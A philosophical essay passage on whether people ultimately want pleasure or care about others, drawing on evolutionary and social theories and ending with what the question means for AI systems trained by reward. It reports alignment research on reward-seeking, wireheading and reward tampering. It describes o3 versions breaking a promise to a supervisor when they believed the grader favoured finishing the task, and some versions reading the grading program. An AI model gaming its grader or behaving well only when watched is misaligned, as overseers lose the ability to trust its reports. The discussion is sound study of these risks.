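A defender of A can argue more strongly from what people believe about death. A martyr who expects to go straight to paradise is giving up a few decades of ordinary life for an eternity of bliss, as someone who wanted only pleasure would. Other people may not really expect to die, since fusion gives people a sense of invulnerability, according to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*. The most informative cases are therefore people like Duncker's atheist, who expect to die and experience nothing afterwards. Some such people surely exist, since people can fuse with secular ideals such as freedom and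 democracy as well as with religious groups.

The research on fusion is limited because most people who say they would die for their group never have to. They give up nothing by saying it, and saying it may feel good.

### Providing for what happens after death

Many people give up pleasure now for events they know they won't live to see. A mother may pay every month for insurance that will support her children if she dies within 20 years, even though she won't be alive to enjoy any payout.

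A hedonist can reply that a mother who buys life insurance is buying peace of mind. She is, but only because she believes the policy is real. Suppose a swindler offered her a worthless policy at half the price, together with a pill that would make her forget it was worthless. She would have the same peace of mind and more money to spend. She should be tempted if she wanted only to feel secure, but she would pay full price for the real policy if she wanted her children to have enough to live on. Inheritances are a less clear case, because relatives may visit more often if they hope for one.

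Researchers have only begun to connect concern for future generations with other kinds of sacrifice. Hidden Brain's *Radical Kindness* lists a 2025 preprint by Grace Bauer and colleagues that links this concern to organ donation. Such a link could show that the same people tend to donate organs and make sacrifices for future generations, but it would not show what they ultimately want.

### Would evolution favour parents who want only the feeling?

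Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely selfish motives. They focused on parents. A child who gets no care will die, so selection should favour whichever motive most reliably makes parents look after their children.

Two hypothetical mothers, Carla and Dora, each notice 98% of their child's emergencies. Carla ultimately wants her child to be safe, and she helps whenever she notices an emergency. Dora ultimately wants only to feel good, but she feels bad when her child is in trouble, and she helps in order to feel better. Her distress is strong enough to make her help in 95% of the emergencies she notices, which is about 93% of all emergencies. She therefore fails her child about 7% of the time, more than three times Carla's rate of 2%.

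In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) doubts that this would have mattered much. People could have evolved a direct desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. They evolved fear instead, which also has to be strong enough at the right moment. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that Carla presumably wants many things besides her child's safety. If her concern for her child outweighs her other desires only 95% of the time, she is no more reliable than Dora.

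Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both motives would be more reliable than a parent with just one, just as a plane with two engines is safer than a plane with one. Stich replies that backup systems have drawbacks and that evolution often doesn't produce them; people have only one heart, for example.

Stich takes another of their arguments more seriously. Dora looks after her baby only because she believes it will make her feel better. Suppose the baby has colic and screams for weeks whatever she does. She may conclude that caring for the baby doesn't make her feel better, and then she has no reason to keep doing it. Carla may be just as miserable, but she still wants the baby to be well.

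Stich answers that Dora's assumption might not be an ordinary belief. The mind contains belief-like states that evidence can hardly change. Many linguists think, for example, that people speak by following grammar rules they can't describe, and that reading a mistaken grammar book doesn't change those rules. If evolution had built the assumption "helping my child will make me feel better" into Dora as a state of this kind, weeks of screaming wouldn't change it. She would be as reliable as Carla, so natural selection wouldn't favor either of them.

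This defence of hedonism depends partly on what "ultimate" means. Dora might now sincerely believe that caring for her baby will never make her feel better, yet still want the baby to be well. By Garson's test, her desire is ultimate because it has survived the loss of her belief that it served another desire. Stich would still call it instrumental because it depends on her desire for pleasure together with the built-in assumption.

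Armin Schulz argued in 2016 that the real advantage of caring directly is efficiency. Dora has to work out what will make her feel best before she works out how to help, and this takes time and attention that Carla can spend on the child. But Schulz thinks efficiency could also favour creatures that help automatically in certain situations, without wanting anything for themselves or others. Piccinini and Schulz argue in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018) that an unlearned desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive when helping them is reliably advantageous from one generation to the next. Parental care seems to meet this condition.

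Turner has asked the more basic question of why a parent who wanted only the feeling would leave fewer descendants. A distant ancestor who cared only about the joy of seeing his son thrive would get that joy most reliably by helping his son thrive. He might have looked for shortcuts, but he had no electrodes and few drugs. Turner also points out that evolution does not seem to have eliminated every shortcut, since people enjoy masturbation although it produces no children.

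Another participant in the discussion asked whether such a father would die for his children. Turner thought he probably wouldn't, and accepted this as some evidence that evolution favoured people who care about the world. Each child carries half of a father's genes, so a father who dies to save three children saves one and a half times as many copies of his genes as he loses. Unless he could easily have more children, selection would favour the sacrifice. But a father who wanted only pleasure would die for them only if he expected life without them to be worse than no life at all. Such emergencies were presumably rare, so this selection may not have been very strong.

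Even if the argument works, it covers only parents' care for their children. *Review of Unto Others* objects that this is the kind of human caring that most easily fits the usual evolutionary explanations. Explaining why someone donates a kidney to a stranger may also require looking at learning and culture. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, argues that even if people are altruistic, evolution alone may not explain why.

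### Altruism as a valuable habit

The psychologist Howard Rachlin argued in 2002 that people learn altruism in the same way as self-control. A man who drinks too much may prefer a drink to no drink each time he is offered one, yet prefer a sober month to a drunken one. To get the sober month, he has to stop deciding one drink at a time. Similarly, a person may lose more than she gains from each kind act, even though a kind life is worth more to her than a selfish one.

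Rachlin's main example is a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. If she stopped to weigh what she might gain and lose, she wouldn't go in. She goes in because the act belongs to a pattern of behaviour that she values too highly to break, even at the risk of her life.

Suppose that 100 kind acts each reduce the woman's reward by one unit, and that being a kind person brings her 150 units over her lifetime. This pattern of kindness leaves her 50 units better off. But if she has 1,000 units of reward ahead of her and the fire carries a 10% risk of death, she loses 100 units on average by going in, twice what she gains from the whole pattern. If she wanted only reward, she should be kind except when it seriously risks her life.

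Rachlin could answer that exceptions destroy habits, as many former smokers have found. That happens with cigarettes because the next temptation comes soon. But burning buildings are so rare that someone could stay outside one and still be kind to everybody for the rest of her life. If she can't bear to make this exception, she probably cares about something besides the rewards of being kind, such as the child inside.

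Rand and Epstein offer a related explanation without this problem. Helping friends, relatives and colleagues usually benefits the helper in the long run, so it becomes automatic. People then help out of habit even when it doesn't benefit them, such as in a fire. In terms of reward, the rescue is a mistake. This explanation fits the rescuers who acted without thinking, but it fits kidney donors less well, because they have plenty of time to notice the mistake.

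At least one rescuer did train himself. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes Frost, who helped stop the attacker at London Bridge in 2019. Growing up in South Africa, he saw the violence of apartheid and bullying at school, and he taught himself to "override" his fear when someone else was in need. This is much like the self-control Rachlin describes, but Frost seems to have built the habit to protect people, so it doesn't explain why he wanted to protect them.

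### Docility and its tax

Society also trains people to help. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, Simon (1990) explains how this training could lead to real sacrifices. He uses the term "docility" for a readiness to learn from other people and accept what they teach.

Docility is very useful because nobody has time to check everything they are told. Most people avoid hot stoves without having touched one, and many watch their cholesterol without having read the medical evidence. But people who accept most of what society teaches will also accept some lessons that benefit others at their own expense. Simon compared these losses to a tax on the benefits of docility.

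Simon measured costs and benefits in numbers of children. Let X be the number of children a person would have without docility or altruism. Docility adds d, and the altruistic acts that come with it subtract c. These acts also benefit everyone, docile or not, by b times p, where b is what each altruist contributes and p is the proportion of altruists. The average numbers of children are then:

altruists: X + d − c + bp

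selfish people: X + bp

The difference is d − c. Altruists therefore have more children as long as:

d > c

Suppose X is 2, d is 0.5, c is 0.2, b is 1 and 40% of people are altruists. Altruists then have 2.7 children on average, and selfish people have 2.4. If children take after their parents, the altruists' share rises to about 43% in the next generation. But if society asks for too much and c rises to 0.6, altruists have on average 0.1 fewer children than selfish people, and their share falls.

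Someone who accepted the useful lessons and rejected those that harmed them would have the most children, 2.9. Simon replies that people can tell the two kinds apart only very imperfectly, and that anyone who examined every lesson would lose much of the benefit of being docile. In the example, accepting every lesson is better if checking them would reduce the number of children by more than 0.2. Guilt and shame also help enforce the lessons, even when people realise they are making a sacrifice.

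Simon assumes in his model that what society teaches is good enough to be worth accepting. Knudsen (2002), in *Simon's Selection Theory*, calls this assumption critical and argues that it can be justified within the model. He also proposes an experiment to compare Simon's explanation of self-sacrifice with one based on helping relatives.

Simon uses "altruism" to mean having fewer children so that others can have more, so his theory leaves open what altruists want. A docile person might give to charity because she learned to feel guilty if she doesn't, which would fit A. She might also have learned that other people's suffering matters, and want to relieve it. Simon says that people learn goals and values from others, not only skills, so his model allows both motives.

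### Exploitation by relatives, leaders and ideas

In Simon's model, other people benefit from what a docile person has learned to do. Several other theories work the same way, and we can treat them all as accounts of exploitation, in which others use a person's learning or trust for their own benefit.

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that parents and children have different genetic interests. Suppose a girl can give up one future child so that her brother has 1.5 more. She shares only half her genes with him, so his extra children do as much to pass on her genes as 0.75 of a child of her own, which is less than she gives up. Her mother is equally related to both children and would gain half a grandchild overall. Selection could therefore favour mothers who bring up their daughters to be kinder to their brothers than is in the daughters' own genetic interests.

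Leaders can do something similar by encouraging soldiers to think of strangers as family. *What Sustains Wars* describes people who see their comrades as a "family-in-arms" and their country as a motherland or fatherland. A harmful idea can spread even when no one benefits from it. Simon mentions models by Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in which a custom that endangers its followers can spread through a whole population.

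Exploitation may explain why people make some of their greatest sacrifices, but like claim C, that past reward formed people's desires, it explains how the desires arose, not what they are for. An army may have had its own motives for teaching a recruit to love his comrades, but when he throws himself on a grenade, he may sincerely want them to live.

A leader who needs people to die has a good reason to make them care about others. Someone who wants only reward will be reluctant to die, because he won't be there to collect it. A leader could promise him paradise or threaten him with disgrace, but these work only if he believes them. The leader doesn't need to promise anything to someone who loves his comrades.

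Exploitation explains some sacrifices better than others. Armies put great effort into training soldiers, and whole nations honour those who die. It is less clear who could be exploiting people who give a kidney to a stranger, since those around them often think they are foolish. Perhaps they are applying a general lesson about kindness more widely than their teachers intended. According to Rhoads and colleagues, altruism is arguably a willingness to let others "exploit" you. But a donor isn't being tricked if she knows how the operation will affect her and who will benefit.

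The best evidence for exploitation would be that people withdraw their help once they learn how others came to benefit from it. Simon's model predicts some withdrawal, because the model depends on people being unable to tell which lessons serve them. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly. They could tell soldiers truthfully how and why the army had encouraged them to love their regiment, check that the soldiers believed it, and then ask what they still wanted.

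If a soldier stopped caring what happened to his comrades, his concern had depended on something he no longer believed, for example that the regiment cared about him too. If he refused to fight but still wanted his comrades to get home safely, he would be rejecting only the army's use of his concern. Similarly, a donor who discovers that a charity has been stealing her money will stop giving to it, but if she then gives to an honest charity that feeds the same children, she probably wanted the children to eat.

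Some people might also carry on only because they would feel guilty if they stopped. To find out, researchers could explain where the guilt came from, give people time for it to fade, and ask them again.

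## What the human case says about AI systems trained by reward

AI developers also use reward to train their systems to be useful to others. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have long worried that such a system might come to want the reward itself. It might do good work while people were checking it, then take control of whatever produces the reward once it could. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected reinforcement learning to lead to wireheading as systems became more intelligent, and concluded that the method "looks unpromising". Turner quotes the passage in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* and objects that Bostrom was ruling out the only method known to have produced values compatible with ours, since people learn by reward too.

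### Dogs, diamonds and webcams

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, developed this point in 2022. A standard puzzle in the field was how to build a machine whose goal is for as many diamonds as possible to exist. One well-known article started from an idealised mathematical agent. Turner and Pope suggested starting from people, because some people already care about diamonds and a real process must have made them care.

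They argue that people learn partly by reward and care about many things in the world besides reward, so learning by reward can produce a learner that cares about the world. The conclusion follows, and it would take only one person who ultimately cares about a dog to establish it. But the argument assumes the world-directed view, that people care about the world itself, so it can't be used to support that view. If people ultimately aimed only at their own future pleasure or reward (claim A), the human case would support Bostrom's worry instead.

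Diamonds may be a poor example. One commenter doubted that anybody values them for their own sake, since people mostly want them as signs of wealth. Another suggested using the wish not to live in an experience machine as the example instead, because that wish is common and no simple sensory reward seems to train it directly, the way orgasm might train an interest in sex.

Earlier in 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that no known training method directs a system's goals toward particular things in the world. At best, he thought, current methods could make a system care about its sense data and its reward. Suppose a trainer gives reward whenever a webcam shows a tidy room. A system could earn the same reward by tidying the room or by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. Yudkowsky worries that a very capable system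 would find the equivalent of the photograph, as Ana did when she preferred a recording of calm breathing to a calm baby.

In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner replies that reward shapes how a system thinks but doesn't specify what it should want. Nobody knows how to make a system reliably care about diamonds, but the same is true of webcam images and reward.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind can care about the world, but he argues that trainers can't choose which part of the world it will care about. The human case gives little reason to think they can. Parents who praise a child for practising the piano may end up with a musician, an adult who craves praise, or someone who gives up the piano for good.

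Yudkowsky also cited evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their goal, and called it the only case we know about. Turner answers that every human life is another case, because people's values also differ from what their reward circuits respond to. Turner thinks this is the better comparison with AI, since a brain and an AI system both change step by step in response to feedback, while evolution selects among genomes. In both comparisons, the learner ends up wanting something other than what the process measured. This is a problem for a developer who needs a system to want one particular thing, but it would also allow a parent shaped by reward to love a child.

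A commenter on Turner's post thought that both sides overlooked language. In the commenter's view, people get most of their values from their society through language, and reward only anchors them. If so, people are weaker evidence about what reward does by itself, but they may be better evidence about language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing before they receive any reward.

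### How strong is the evidence from people?

One example shows that something is possible, but developers need to know how likely it is. In a later exchange, a commenter told Turner that the human case hardly bears on this. The disagreement is easiest to follow with two hypotheses. According to R, learners trained by reward usually come to want reward. According to W, they usually come to want other things. The observation that people care about the world favours W over R by the likelihood ratio:

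P(people care about the world, if W is true) / P(people care about the world, if R is true)

The numerator can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the denominator. If people would probably care about the world even if R were true, the observation is weak evidence about R. The commenter put that probability at 80% and concluded that the ratio could be at most 1.25.

The comment attaches the 80% to W, which must be a slip, because that wouldn't limit the ratio to 1.25. With a numerator of 0.8 and a denominator of 0.01, for example, the ratio would be 80. The limit does follow if the 80% belongs to R, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. Turner put the same probability at about 0.2, which allows a ratio of up to 5.

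Turner later conceded that fathers' willingness to die for their children is some evidence that evolution favoured people who care about the world, and put it at perhaps one bit. One bit doubles the odds. Odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2, would become 1 to 2, or about 0.33. Here is how far each figure could move someone who began by thinking R and W equally likely:

| Chance that people would care about the world if R were true | Largest possible ratio | Highest resulting probability of W |
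|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the commenter) | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.33 (Turner, after the extra bit) | 3 | 75% |
| 0.2 (Turner) | 5 | 83% |

These are upper limits. The commenter thought the many differences between brains and neural networks reduced the effect on the odds to less than 10%, which would raise someone's probability from 50% to at most about 52%.

The numbers differ because the two disagree about evolution. The commenter thought that evolution could select among reward circuits and add other mechanisms to them. If ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants, evolution could have kept adjusting those circuits until people cared, even if most reward circuits produce creatures that want only reward. People would then be an exception produced by selection. Turner wasn't sure that reward-seeking ancestors would have had fewer descendants, and doubted that evolution could easily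 have changed such a basic feature of how brains learn. On that view, people are closer to a random sample of reward learners, which makes them better evidence about AI systems trained by reward.

The commenter is right that selection weakens the inference, and a developer who picks a convenient training method can't assume it has the features that evolution selected. But people still provide some evidence. Pope replied to a similar objection that the Wright brothers didn't need to evolve a bird. If researchers could work out how a brain comes to care about a dog, they might copy that process without repeating the evolutionary search that produced it.

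### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Researchers can now test AI systems directly. After a language model learns from text, developers often train it further on tasks such as programming. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and the score serves as the reward. As long as the grader gives high scores to what users want, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to help users.

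To tell whether a model is seeking reward or trying to do what users want, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, taught models that graders and users want different things. Telling a model this in its instructions doesn't work well, because it may suspect a test. For example, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

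The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the marks that graders prefer in its documents, the model is following the grader. The documents had to cover both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might apply it to users too.

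Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. This increase was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and uncertain on the other two. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, with no grader involved. So the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to any authority they had read about.

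Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
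| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The beliefs changed the early version's rate of breaking the promise by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and the researchers warn that this kind of honesty may not last once a model thinks nobody is grading it.

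Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes cheating by an AI system from reward-seeking. A well-known program that played a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of reward and so can't have been seeking it. A model can also behave well for the sake of reward, for example by avoiding a dishonest shortcut only because it expects the grader to notice.

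The change in o3 doesn't seem to happen in every model. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking, or the method works less well on that model.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

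In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training on many kinds of task can favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind. As a simplified example, suppose a model needs 20 rounds of practice to learn a trick for one kind of task and 200 to learn the general habit. If all 1,000 rounds of training use the same kind of task, the model will master the trick long before the habit. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each kind gets only 10, too few to learn any trick, but the model can still practice the habit in all 1,000.

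*Physics of RL* had earlier arrived at a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward became dominant by the end if there was enough variety, even when it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took.

However, trying to do what the user wants also works across many tasks, and it would earn as much reward as reward-seeking if graders always rewarded exactly that. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders make mistakes, or when it is easier to guess what a grader will reward than what a user wants. So the prediction doesn't imply that varied training must produce a system that seeks only reward.

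Human life is far more varied than a set of programming tasks, so the same reasoning gives some support to the version of A about pleasure, but little to the version about the reward signal. Hardly anyone in history has known that their brain contained a reward signal, whereas some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it. Everyone can notice pleasure, and a child can ask "What would be most fun?" at the beach, at school and at a party. This is a reason to expect people to develop a general desire for pleasure, as most evidently do, but they could have that desire and still care about their friends.

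### What AI systems can tell us about people

Even the late version of o3 may not have wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, whatever its reason. Such a model might try to please the grader only so that training doesn't alter some other goal. The question about people concerns their ultimate desires. To compare the model with people, researchers would have to convince it that the grader's verdict no longer affected anything else it wanted, then see whether it still tried to please the grader.

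It is also unclear what goal such a model has. A grader's approval is a fact about the world outside the model, much as an examiner's approval is for a student. Someone could offer the model a choice between satisfying the grader and changing the stored score, as the philosophers did with Soares's stamp collector. A model that satisfied the grader would be more like a person who wants approval than one who wants a signal in their own brain.

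Anyone who treats people as good evidence about AI systems should, to be consistent, also treat AI systems as evidence about people. If most systems trained by reward turned out to want reward for its own sake, Turner would have more reason to doubt that people are different. This would be weaker evidence for the commenter, who argued that evolution could have made people an exception.

The method used on o3 is more relevant to the human question than the result is, because researchers change what a learner believes about reward and then observe how the learner behaves. Cialdini tried something similar on people, using the supposed mood-freezing drug.
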